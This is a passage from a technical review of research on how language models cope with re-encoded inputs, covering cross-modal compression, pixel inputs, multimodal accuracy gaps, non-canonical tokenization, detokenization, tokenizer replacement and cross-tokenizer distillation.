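The two small transformers, trained only on Wikipedia, roughly doubled the size of the images they were meant to compress. The larger one compressed Wikipedia much better than the smaller one but did worse on everything else, and it did slightly worse on speech than on random bytes. The same effect appeared in the two-symbol example, where swapping the symbols hurt a more confident predictor more.

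Chinchilla's results are less surprising next to those of gzip, which has no training and uses only repeated strings and common bytes in the piece of data it is compressing. Gzip reduced the size of the images by 31%, compared with 52% for the largest Chinchilla. It therefore achieved well over half of Chinchilla's saving on images, and it achieved more than three quarters of the saving on speech. PNG is also an easy format to beat. In a later test on photographs of faces, PNG compressed the images to 42.6% of their original size, while the newer JPEG-XL compressed them to 26.0%.

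The comparison also assumes that whoever decompresses the file already has Chinchilla. At two bytes per weight, the largest version is 140 gigabytes, while the images totaled one gigabyte.

### Small models trained on known mixtures

Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues counted the size of the model and controlled its training data. They built seven training sets of 165 gigabytes each. Three contained a single kind of data (text, images or audio), three combined two kinds, with 82.5 gigabytes of each, and the last combined all three, with 55 gigabytes of each. The text was mostly Wikipedia, plus books, patents, scientific papers and written instructions. The images were colour photographs from ImageNet, and the audio was voice recordings in many languages.

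The researchers trained transformers of 0.8 to 40.3 megabytes on raw bytes, without a tokenizer, for about two passes through the data. They then froze the weights and used the models to compress one gigabyte each of Reddit posts, photographs of celebrities' faces and audiobooks. All three test sets came from different sources than the training data, so there was some covariate shift even when a text model compressed text. The score was the combined size of the compressed file and the model, divided by the size of the original file.

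Models trained on the kind of data they were tested on compressed text and audio better than standard programs did, and images slightly worse. The best models reduced text to 21.7% of its original size, audio to 48.7% and images to 28.5%, compared with 28.6% for the general-purpose program LZMA2 on text, 53.8% for FLAC on audio and 26.0% for JPEG-XL on images. The best single model trained on all three kinds of data did only slightly worse than the best model for each, averaging 34.9% over the three test sets compared with 33.0%.

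The models failed to beat the standard compressors on kinds of data missing from their training. A further experiment tested for subtler transfer by training on smaller portions of each set. A model trained on 33 gigabytes of text alone compressed text better than one trained on 82.5 gigabytes of text plus 82.5 gigabytes of images or audio. Adding the other data therefore did not visibly help with text and probably did some harm, perhaps because a small network has to divide its weights between the two kinds of data.

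### What explains the difference?

Counting the model's size as part of the compressed data explains very little of the failure. A 40-megabyte model adds only four percentage points to the compression rate when the data is a gigabyte, and the small transformers that Delétang and colleagues trained failed even without this penalty. Counting size does limit which models are worth testing, since a model with 500 million weights would take up a gigabyte by itself.

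Larger models seem to transfer better. Chinchilla's score on images improved from 62.2% with 1 billion weights to 54.7% with 7 billion and 48.0% with 70 billion. But the largest jump in the table is between the transformer with 3.2 million weights and the smallest Chinchilla, and these models also differed in their training text and tokenizers. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues trained models of up to about 20 million weights on about 1,650 times as much text as Delétang and colleagues gave their small transformers. These models still showed little transfer, so more text was apparently not enough at that size. Neither team trained a series of models from 20 million to 1 billion weights on the same text, which would show where transfer begins.

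Another possibility is that a large model learns from varied documents how to work out the statistics of an unfamiliar one as it reads. Chinchilla's compression improved over the course of each piece, which fits this explanation, but any adaptive compressor would also improve. Shuffling the pixels within each patch would be more informative, because it keeps the frequency of each brightness but destroys the relations between neighbouring pixels. If the model's score barely changed, the model would only be tracking frequencies. Neither paper includes this test.

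Chinchilla's training data may also have included images or sound encoded as text on websites. Delétang and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely, and did not test it. Even without encoded images, web pages and code contain tables and long lists of numbers, from which a model might learn something useful about pixels that it would not learn from ordinary prose.

The last possible explanation is the way pixels are converted to symbols. The small transformers and Chinchilla both received halved greyscale bytes, so the halving can't explain the gap between them, although only Chinchilla's input then went through a tokenizer. The halving might explain part of the difference between the two papers. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues did not halve their bytes, and values above 127 are uncommon in Western-language text, so a network trained on that text would have had little exposure to half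 of the byte values a photograph can contain. Neither study compared the two encodings on the same network.

### Giving a language model pixels

More recent work shows how much the encoding of pixels can matter for a large model. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LUMI*, used a version of Llama with 3 billion weights to compress 12 colour photographs from the standard Kodak set. Uncompressed, each pixel takes 24 bits, eight each for its red, green and blue values. The simplest method writes these values as decimal numbers and takes the probability of the next value from the model's ordinary predictions for number tokens.

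Their replacement describes each colour value by seven numbers instead of turning it into text. Three of the numbers indicate the channel, and the other four are *u* − ½, (*u* − ½)², sin 2π*u* and cos 2π*u*, where *u* is the brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. A small trained network converts the seven numbers into a vector that Llama takes as input in place of a token's embedding. A trained vector marks the pixel's row and column. A second small network converts Llama's output into probabilities for the 256 possible values, while Llama's own weights stay frozen.

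| Method | Bits per pixel |
|---|---|
| JPEG-XL | 8.95 |
| Pixels as text, no instructions | 17.73 |
| Pixels as text, with a short description of the data | 12.60 |
| Pixels as text, with the description and a trained prefix | 9.43 |
| Pixels as text, with fine-tuning | 8.60 |
| New input and output networks, Llama frozen | 8.56 |

Describing every three values as the colour of one pixel in a flattened image saved about five bits per pixel without any training, so Llama could evidently predict pixels much better than it did from the numbers alone. The trained prefix, a set of 16 vectors placed before the data, removed most of the remaining gap with JPEG-XL.

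Fine-tuning with pixels written as text worked almost as well as the new networks, so this notation is not a fundamental obstacle. But its results depend on the tokenizer. Llama's tokenizer encodes "255" as one token, while those of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models split it into three. The new networks also did better on unfamiliar images. When Tian and colleagues trained on photographs and medical images and tested on satellite images, the new networks needed 7.96 bits per pixel and the fine-tuned model needed 8.81.

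It is harder to tell how much of this performance comes from Llama's training on text. The new networks were trained on more than 18,000 small patches of Kodak photographs, and Tian and colleagues did not test them with a frozen language model whose weights were random. Larger Qwen3 models compressed medical images better, from 11.58 bits per pixel at 0.6 billion weights to 9.98 at 14 billion. That improvement may come from training on text, but a larger random network would also give the output network more features to choose from, and the trained parts grow with the width of the language model.

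Some designers of compressors no longer use a common encoding for all kinds of data. In *OmniZip*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) criticise converting images to ASCII and instead give each kind of data its own symbols, such as word fragments for text and individual colour values for images. Their network also processes different kinds of data with partly separate sets of weights. They train it on every kind of data it will compress, so its good results don't show that what a model learns from one kind carries over to another.

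### Starting from text-trained weights

Transfer is easier to find when the model can keep learning. In 2021, Lu and colleagues claimed that on tasks outside language, a language model with most of its weights frozen could match or beat both a fully fine-tuned model and a network trained from scratch. This suggested that training on text had produced something close to a general-purpose computer. *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (Rothermel, Li and colleagues, 2021) traced the result to poorly chosen learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each training step. With well-chosen rates, text-trained models matched or beat training from scratch on every task, but only if all the weights could change.

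In *Better Together*, Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit for image classification. They put the transformer layers of BERT, a 2018 language model, into a network that reads an image as a sequence of small patches. They trained the layer that turns patches into vectors from scratch. On ImageNet, the network did better than one with random starting weights, whether they fine-tuned BERT's layers or froze them.

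The frozen result does not necessarily contradict Rothermel and colleagues, because a frozen language model can perform better than a frozen random network and still perform worse than a network that trains all its weights on images. Gupta and colleagues attribute the benefit to what BERT learned about meaning, but trained weights may also be easier to optimise than random ones for reasons unrelated to meaning. Shuffling BERT's weights within each layer, or starting from a model trained on meaningless sequences, would help separate the two explanations.

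Gupta and colleagues also asked why text should help with images when no text describes any particular image. In their mathematical model, some hidden factors *θ* affect both kinds of data. An image is a weighted combination of these shared factors, factors that affect only images, and noise. A text is a different combination of the shared factors, text-only factors, and noise. Because the samples are independent, the information that images and texts give about *θ* adds up.

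Suppose *θ* is a single number and there are no other factors. Ten images each measure it with a noise variance of 1, so their average has a variance of 1/10 = 0.1. If we add ten texts that are not paired with the images and each measure *θ* with a noise variance of 4, the variance of the best estimate falls to 1/(10 + 10/4) = 0.08.

The proof assumes that the weights in these combinations are known, which is a large assumption when the representation changes. A learner that did not know whether the texts measured *θ* or −*θ* could not simply average them with the images. In practice, it has to discover how the texts and images are related, which is usually the hard part.

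In an experiment by Gupta and colleagues, category labels supplied much of the link between text and images. They trained one classifier on both images and written descriptions of the same categories, and set its starting weights for each category to the average vector of that category's descriptions. Average accuracy on nine image datasets rose from 81.5% to 84.0%, and accuracy on car models rose from 79.5% to 86.4%. With a single labelled image per category and a frozen image network, the average rose from 45.5% to 51.4%. Text about unrelated subjects did not improve accuracy.

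They also estimated how many words of text helped as much as one more photograph in recognising breeds of cats and dogs. It took about 1,034 words when the image and text networks had been trained separately, but only 228 with CLIP, whose two networks had been trained together on captioned pictures. Text therefore helped more when the networks had already learned something about how it relates to images.

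### The same question in words and in pictures

Many current models train on both images and text, but they still often answer a question less accurately when part or all of it is a picture. GPT-5 did so on the chess, chemistry, music and graph problems in SEAM.

In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) tested 42 models, including versions of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.6. They took MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, and replaced words for concrete things with generated pictures. For example, a question about a car might show a picture of a petrol tank in place of the words. The final set has 1,516 questions with an average of 4.6 pictures each.

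Every model did worse with the pictures, losing 19.6 percentage points on average. The losses ranged from 4.2 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B, an older open model. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer, lost 10.1 points on average, while the others lost 25.5. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step raised their accuracy on both versions but did not reliably narrow the gap. Among open models without reasoning training, a tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a gap only 2.8 points smaller.

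Hua and colleagues ran two controls to find the cause of the accuracy loss. When they kept all the words and added blank white images, accuracy stayed within one point of the text version, so the extra length did not cause the loss. When they replaced each word with an image of the same word, accuracy fell much less than with ordinary pictures. They conclude that most of the loss comes from recognising what the pictures show.

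Part of the gap may instead come from the pictures themselves. Replacing a word with a picture is not a re-encoding, because a picture of a petrol tank could also stand for "car part" or "metal container". When two people were tested on identifying the intended concept, they were right 92.0% and 89.2% of the time, where guessing would score 25%. At that rate, with four or five pictures per question, a person would misread at least one picture in about a third of the questions. People could often use context to correct the mistake, but nobody measured how well they answer the full questions, so we don't know how small the gap could be for an ideal reader.

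The selection of questions also favours text. Hua and colleagues kept a question only if Gemini 2.0 Flash answered it correctly in words, failed when the key words were missing, and succeeded again when captions replaced the pictures. They did not require any model to succeed with the pictures. The ranking of nine models stayed the same when they chose questions with GPT-5 mini instead, but they used the same selection rule. The comparison between models is therefore more reliable than the size of the gap.

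The size of a model's gap also depends on the test. Eight models have results on both this test and SEAM. Models that were more accurate on one tended to be more accurate on the other, with correlations of 0.81 for text and 0.91 for pictures, but the correlation between their gaps was −0.03. This is a rough estimate from only eight models, but it suggests that how much accuracy a model loses on pictures of everyday objects does little to predict how much it loses on chess diagrams or molecules.

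An image of a page of text is a cleaner test because a person can still read the original words. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) tests more than 30 models on plain text and on images of the same text. Many that did well on the plain text did markedly worse on the images, and the gap grew as the text became harder to read. Using a separate program to extract the words narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Some of the remaining loss may come from how models respond to an image, even when they can read it. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) reports that models wrote much shorter answers when a problem came as an image and skipped the step-by-step work they did for plain text. Training them on their own reasoning from the text versions, paired with the images, closed the gap. The models could therefore already use the solution method, but the image did not trigger it.

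### Visual errors on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

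The text and picture questions test different things, so the figure doesn't show how many of the errors would disappear if someone described the pictures in words. The figure also depends on how many of the questions are visual and how hard they are. The questions were developed from ones that at least one of five models had already got wrong, which would concentrate the test on those models' weak points. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also finds consistent weaknesses but has no text versions for comparison.

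Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text. Hua and colleagues found smaller gaps in reasoning models, but their tasks were different. A model that can't identify a picture in an exam question may be able to infer the missing word from the rest of the sentence. The question about the mugs has no such context, and a model that has misjudged which ones are steaming can't correct the count by thinking for longer.

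## What happens to a language model when its vocabulary or tokenization changes?

Language models work surprisingly well when familiar text is split into unfamiliar tokens, but they fail when familiar tokens are given the wrong embeddings. Both changes re-encode the text without removing any information. The difference seems to come from the network's first layers, which combine tokens into words and need the right vectors to do so.

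### Changing one thing about English

In *Oolong*, Wu, Tamkin and Papadimitriou (2022) studied what makes it hard for a model trained on English to learn another language. They made artificial versions of English that each differed from it in one way, because real languages differ from English in many ways at once. Some versions put the words in French order, reverse order or random order. In others, they left the text unchanged and either shuffled the model's embedding table, so that each token got another token's vector, or replaced the table with new random numbers.

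They tested RoBERTa, a 2019 model trained to fill in missing words, on GLUE, a set of nine English tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. In one condition, they fine-tuned RoBERTa directly on the altered tasks. In the other, they first trained it on 15 million tokens of altered Wikipedia text, less than half a percent of its original training data. The table gives the average of the nine scores, where 1 is perfect.

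| Change | Fine-tuning only | 15 million extra tokens first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| French word order | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Reversed word order | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Random word order | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Shuffled embeddings | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| New random embeddings | 0.50 | 0.66 |

RoBERTa almost fully recovered from French word order. Randomizing the word order did much less damage than shuffling the embeddings, although it is the only change in the table that destroys information about the text. DeBERTa, a similar model, and XLM-R, a multilingual one, showed the same pattern.

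The averages combine tasks with very different results. On the largest test of whether one sentence follows from another, shuffling the embeddings cut accuracy from 88% to 34%, which is about chance for three possible answers. The extra training brought it back to 72%. On a test of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, shuffling cut the score from 0.58 to zero, and the extra training raised it only to 0.05.

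Wu and colleagues' conclusion that models cannot recover from changes to the embeddings applies only to the amount of training they tried. Training on 15 million tokens closed more than half of the gap for shuffled embeddings, and more text might have closed the rest. An ideal learner would lose less than a twentieth of a bit per token over that much text, so the difficulty comes from how the network learns.

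They also gave RoBERTa tokenizers designed for French and Dutch, along with new random embeddings. After the extra training, the average was 0.65 or 0.66 whichever tokenizer they used, and they concluded that a good tokenizer matters little until the model has good embeddings. But with fine-tuning alone, the French and Dutch tokenizers did better than RoBERTa's own, at 0.63 and 0.64 against 0.50. This may be because these tokenizers cut English into short, common pieces (the Dutch one turned "tension" into "te", "n" and "sion"), which leaves fewer vectors to learn and more examples of each.

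### The same text in different pieces

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The method starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring tokens that is most frequent in a large body of text, adding each merged pair to the vocabulary. The tokenizer splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order, so a given text always gets the same tokenization, called the canonical tokenization. But the vocabulary still contains the smaller pieces, so "cat" could also be split into "c" and "at", or into three single letters. The number of possible tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text.

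Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested language models on 20 benchmarks after splitting the prompts into tokens differently from usual, without training the models further. When they split the text at random into smaller valid tokens, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its usual performance on average, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept 87.7%, and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct kept 73.1%. When they split it into single characters, the models kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%, respectively. Performance generally fell as the pieces became smaller.

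These percentages make the weaker models look better than they are, because a model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. On one set of science questions, splitting the text into characters lowered OLMo's score from 77.0% to 32.4%. The lower score is 42% of the original, but guessing alone would get about 25% of the questions right.

Even so, Qwen lost little with no chance to adapt, while RoBERTa did badly after fine-tuning. The models and tests differ, but the results are easy to reconcile. When "table" is split into "ta" and "ble", each piece keeps the embedding it acquired in training from other words with the same letters. After a shuffle, the token for "table" may have the vector previously used for "river", so what the later layers learned about that vector is misleading. Networks trained on arithmetic-coded text had a related problem, since their tokens had no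 stable meaning to learn. This explanation also fits the finding that smaller pieces do more harm, because a single letter appears in thousands of words and its vector gives little indication of any one of them.

### Spelling mistakes that are not there

Unusual tokens do affect a model's ability to judge spelling. Zheng and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B pairs of words, one misspelled and the other spelled correctly but split into unusual tokens, and asked which was misspelled. The instruction-tuned version was right 55.8% of the time and the base version, which had only been pretrained, was right 48.2% of the time, both close to chance. But when asked to repeat a word given in unusual tokens, both versions were right more than 90% of the time.

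This probably explains why base models respond so badly to such text. A base model continues a document in the same style, so if the document seems full of mistakes, the model makes more. One answer to a request for a recipe began "I aam glade tio hear". Instruction tuning teaches a model to write a fluent answer whatever the question looks like. When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small base model on instructions, 79% of the words in its answers to character-level prompts were common English words. When they left out the formatting that separates the question from the answer, the figure was 7%.

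Some tasks become easier when text is tokenized differently, because the canonical tokenization, though most familiar to the model, obscures useful information. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". Grouping them from the right gives "1", "000" and "000", so each group has a fixed place value. This raised Llama's accuracy on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%. Splitting computer code into single characters raised the model's accuracy at choosing the right description of the code from 68.6% to 82.9%.

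### Languages other than English

English may be an unusually easy case because it gets a large share of the vocabulary in most tokenizers. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeated the experiment with six tasks in 27 languages. The table gives the average loss as a percentage of each model's usual score.

| Model | Random valid tokens | Single characters |
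|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

The same Llama model lost 12.3% with random tokens in the English tests by Zheng and colleagues, though the tasks were different. Losses were larger in languages whose words the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces. Likewise, among English questions with similar results under canonical tokenization, a model was less likely to answer correctly after recutting if the canonical version had more tokens per word.

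Splitting a text into smaller pieces also produces more tokens, which could be what causes the losses. Ghosh and Jyothi tested this by using only alternative tokenizations within 5% of the canonical length. Most of the loss remained, so where the text is split matters apart from length.

The study doesn't separate fragmentation from other disadvantages. Languages with fragmented words also tend to have less training text, and either could make a model fragile. The averages leave out nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, because Qwen's tokenizer already splits their text almost into single characters, so there was little left to vary.

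Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 1,100 English science questions, each in up to 30 different tokenizations, to make it more robust. Averaged over all the languages tested, the best version raised accuracy on randomly tokenized questions from 71.8% to 74.8%. Fine-tuning on 30 normally tokenized copies of each question raised it nearly as much, to 73.7%, although Ghosh and Jyothi call the varied tokenizations an effective remedy. Accuracy on normally tokenized questions rose by a similar proportion, so the model still lost about 8.6% of its accuracy when questions were tokenized randomly, about as much as before fine-tuning.

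### How the early layers assemble words

A model that can read "ta" and "ble" as "table" must combine the two pieces somewhere, a process researchers call detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to a 2022 study that found neurons responding to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian".

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether Llama2-7B internally reassembles words that have been split. They took words that normally form one token, cut them into two to five pieces and fed the pieces to the model. After each layer, they compared the vector at the last piece with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. For 93.2% of the words, the closest match in at least one layer was the original whole word. When the words had typing errors instead of cuts, the figure was 66%.

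Words that always take several tokens have no embedding of their own to compare. For these words, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the vector from the last token into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. The model wrote out the full word for 77.4% of them, even though it had never received such a vector as input. No layer's vector worked for the other 22.6%, which suggests that the model has no single vector for those words, although the method might also have missed some.

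These results show that the information is there, but not which parts of the network put it there. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, worked out what each part contributes by comparing pairs of cut words in Llama2-7B. Each word's score measures the similarity between the vector at its last piece, near the end of the network, and the vector for the same word as one token. A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

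The model assembles "po" and "or" into "poor" well (0.91), but assembles "err" and "or" into "error" badly (0.48). The last piece is the same in both, so any difference must come from information about the first piece. Busigin and Pinter copied the second layer's attention output from the successful run into the failed one. Across 6,409 such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap between the failed and successful results, moving the failed run toward the other word, as if "err" and "or" spelled "poor".

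They then used pairs with the same first piece, such as "fo" and "lder" (0.94) against "fo" and "od" (0.51). Copying the attention output now closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output in the same layer closed 53%. Attention seems to bring a signal about the earlier piece to the last position, where the feed-forward network combines it with the piece already there. When they copied attention outputs between ordinary two-word phrases, such as "the cat" and "a cat", the effect was about an eighth as large, so the mechanism is fairly specific to broken words.

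Splitting a word in the wrong place can change what a model predicts next. After "ad" and "vanced", Llama2 predicts much the same next words as it does after "advanced" as a single token. After "advance" and "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". In general, when the vector assembled from the pieces was among the 20% most similar to the whole-word vector, the model's top prediction for the next token matched the usual one 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the least similar 20%.

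Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested. In models that encode the distance between tokens by rotating vectors, as most recent ones do, assembly took one to five layers. In older models that learn a separate vector for each position in the text, it took five to ten. But the method needs a whole-word vector for comparison, so all the test words were ones the tokenizer normally leaves whole. The method can't be applied to the rare words and names that models have to assemble all the time.

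### When every letter is a token

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied language models given text cut into single characters. They counted a canonical token as recovered if it was among the five closest matches to the vector at any position in the text. At the best layer, models recovered 51% to 97% of the canonical tokens.

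To test whether the models use these recovered words, Yang and colleagues removed each word's direction from the vectors at its own letters. Accuracy fell sharply when they started in the early layers but hardly changed when they started later. Preventing the letters of a word from attending to each other had a similar effect, and doing so in only the first five layers reduced the number of tokens the models recovered.

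Recovery alone does not explain why some models are more robust than others. On a set of easy science questions given as individual characters, Llama-3.2-3B recovered 69.9% of the tokens but lost 35.8 percentage points of accuracy, while Qwen2.5-7B recovered only 53.8% and lost 2.3 points. Timing may be part of the reason, since Llama recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers and the rest too late to be useful. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family also lost less accuracy, with a drop of 24.5 points at 1.5 billion weights, 6.7 at 3 billion and 2.3 at 7 billion. Yang and colleagues found no single design feature that explains the differences between families.

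### Giving a model new embeddings

People often want to replace a model's tokenizer, for example because it splits Turkish or computer code into too many tokens, or because they want to combine two models with different vocabularies. The new vocabulary will contain tokens for which the model has no embedding. The model usually needs two vectors for each of these tokens, one to represent it as input and one to calculate how likely it is to come next.

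The simplest remedy uses the old embeddings. *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) starts from a common version, called Fast Vocabulary Transfer:

1. If a token is in both vocabularies, copy its old vector.
2. If it is new, cut it with the old tokenizer and average the vectors of the pieces.
3. If neither is possible, draw a random vector with the same overall statistics as the old ones.

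A new token for "Libertarian" would start with the average of the vectors for "Libert" and "arian". Averaging ignores order, so "takeover" and "overtake" would get the same vector if the old tokenizer split both into "take" and "over".

Other methods choose more carefully which existing vectors to combine. FOCUS builds each new token's vector as a weighted average of the vectors of tokens that the two vocabularies share, with more weight on tokens that are similar to the new one, as measured by a separate, simpler language model. *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) uses a second model that already has the new token. It expresses the token's vector in that model as a combination of a few shared tokens' vectors, then uses the same combination of those tokens' vectors in the first model.

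These methods need little or no training, but they usually make the model worse. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) cites evidence that replacing a tokenizer or changing it heavily takes extensive further pretraining, and that larger additions to the vocabulary take longer. According to *Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer* (Minixhofer, Ponti and Vulić, 2024), earlier work typically trained on hundreds of billions of tokens.

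### Predicting embeddings with another network

Minixhofer, Ponti and Vulić trained a hypernetwork, a second network that produces the embeddings for any tokenizer. It splits each new token into pieces with the old tokenizer, as in averaging, but then passes the pieces' old embeddings through several transformer layers, which can learn how the pieces combine and take their order into account.

The hypernetwork trains on thousands of made-up tokenizers. Each training step collects every short string in a pool of texts, adds random noise to the strings' frequencies, and makes a vocabulary from the highest-scoring strings. The hypernetwork predicts embeddings for this vocabulary, the language model uses them to predict some text, and the hypernetwork is adjusted to reduce the error. Once trained, it can predict embeddings for a new tokenizer without further training.

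"Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer" replaced XLM-R's tokenizer with a separate one for each of 13 languages and tested whether the model could tell if one sentence follows from another. Accuracy fell from 72.6% to 68.4% when the embeddings for the new tokens were set by averaging, to 68.6% with FOCUS, and to 71.2% with a hypernetwork. The new tokenizers shortened the texts by up to about a fifth, measured in tokens. On code, a 7-billion-weight model lost about 3%. Further training on less than a billion tokens closed the remaining gap.

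Later results on a broader set of tests are less encouraging. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) trained an improved hypernetwork for Gemma 2, a model with about 2 billion weights. When the model was given a new tokenizer without any training on it, its average score fell from 61.8 to 53.0 with GPT-2's tokenizer and to 51.9 with Llama 3's. It still did fairly well at completing descriptions of everyday situations, but its score on the exam questions in MMLU fell from 56.9 to 45.0 and 38.6, respectively. A small loss on one kind of test is therefore weak evidence of how much of its overall ability a model has kept.

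### Learning from the original model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of another, the teacher. To change a model's tokenizer, one can use the original as the teacher and a copy with new embeddings as the student. The usual method compares their probabilities for every possible next token, which is impossible when the two vocabularies differ.

*Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) describes an early, crude solution that sorts each model's probabilities from highest to lowest and matches them by rank, ignoring which token each probability belongs to. *TokAlign* (2025) matches old tokens to new ones, and uses these matches to replace the vocabulary of a model called Pythia with Gemma's. Pythia could then learn from stronger models token by token, which worked better than training on the text they produced.

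Approximate likelihood matching, the method in *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation*, needs no match between individual tokens:

1. Cut the same text with both tokenizers.
2. Find the shortest stretches where both have a boundary at the start and the end.
3. Multiply the token probabilities within each stretch to get each model's probability for it.
4. Adjust the student until its probabilities match the teacher's.

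Suppose the teacher gives "Libert" a probability of 0.2 and then "arian" 0.9. The student, which has a single token for "Libertarian", should give it 0.18. The comparison isn't exact, because a token can carry information about what comes next. If a vocabulary contains "World", text tokenized as "Worl" almost certainly doesn't continue with "d". The method partly corrects for this by including the probability that a word ends at the boundary.

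The experiments used about 0.6 billion tokens of training text. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks and compares distillation with ordinary training on the same data, starting from averaged embeddings. Combining the two methods gave the best results for bytes.

| Model and new tokenizer | Original | Ordinary training | With distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2 tokenizer | 58.0 | 51.6 | 55.1 |
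| Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2 tokenizer | 59.3 | 55.7 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, bytes | 58.0 | 46.5 | 51.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, bytes | 59.3 | 52.6 | 53.5 |

Llama's average score fell with the Qwen2 tokenizer only because its score on Chinese exam questions dropped from 40.2 to 33.3. Its average on the other six benchmarks rose slightly. Gemma's losses were spread over more of the benchmarks.

*Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* points out that the method is limited because it gives the student only one number for each stretch of text. The student learns how much probability the teacher assigned to the actual words, but not which other words the teacher assigned probability to.

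### Converting a model to bytes

Switching to bytes is the most drastic change in the table, because the model has to spell out every word and sequences become several times longer. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) converted the 7-billion-weight model Olmo 3 with much smaller losses by leaving most of it unchanged. A small new network reads the bytes and groups them into patches, the original transformer processes the patches, and another small network turns its output back into bytes.

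In the first stage, they froze the original transformer and trained only the new parts to imitate the old tokenizer and embeddings, using 9.8 billion tokens of text. One new part learned to put patch boundaries where the old tokenizer would have put them. To do this well, it needs the next byte as input, because the old tokenizer's boundaries also depend on later text. For example, the old tokenizer makes "Wor" a token before an exclamation mark, but not before "ld". With that byte, the new part's boundaries were more than 99% accurate. In the second stage, they trained the whole model on 39.3 billion tokens, which they estimated to be less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget.

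| Tests | Olmo 3 | Bolmo |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and characters | 56.0 | 75.1 |
| Code | 39.5 | 40.7 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 48.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 66.3 | 65.5 |
| Multiple choice, other | 77.7 | 75.8 |
| Open questions and completion | 72.4 | 70.9 |

The largest loss was in mathematics. Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of the remaining losses to the extra training itself, since Olmo 3 also got worse when they trained it further on the same data without changing its tokenizer. Bolmo scored higher than Olmo 3 on code and was more likely to solve a problem at least once in 16 attempts, but on several of the tests it was less likely to solve it on the first attempt. Bolmo's training also included 75 million tokens of exercises about characters, which gave it an advantage on spelling, though it still beat a version of Olmo 3 trained on the same exercises.

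Bolmo reads bytes but keeps parts of the old tokenizer. It copies the tokenizer's boundaries and adds to each byte's vector the old embedding of the longest token that ends at that byte. It works more like the original model with a translator attached than like a model that learned to read bytes from the beginning.

Minixhofer and colleagues also took a version of Olmo 3 trained to follow instructions, calculated how its transformer weights differed from those of the ordinary version, and added the differences to Bolmo's weights. With no further training, Bolmo's score on a test of following instructions rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, about the same as the instruction-trained Olmo 3's 66.9%. This probably would not have worked unless Bolmo's inner layers still represented words in much the same way as before. The method also requires the instruction-trained layers to work with the original embeddings,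 which Minixhofer and colleagues found they usually do, especially in larger models.

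## Can a language model work in a code or language it has not seen?

Language models can decode a few well-known ciphers without retraining, and they can learn part of a new code from examples in the prompt. In tests so far, they have done much worse with a new code than with the same content in ordinary text, and they have often failed on codes no more complicated than ones they could read.

Most of these tests used models from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best current models can do. The comparisons within each test are more informative because they suggest what the models relied on.

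### Ciphers from the training data

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so anyone who can decode one of the 25 possible shifts should be able to decode the rest. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on all 25. The prompt gave the shift and one example sentence in both plain and enciphered form. The models then had to decode 100 ordinary sentences from a news site.

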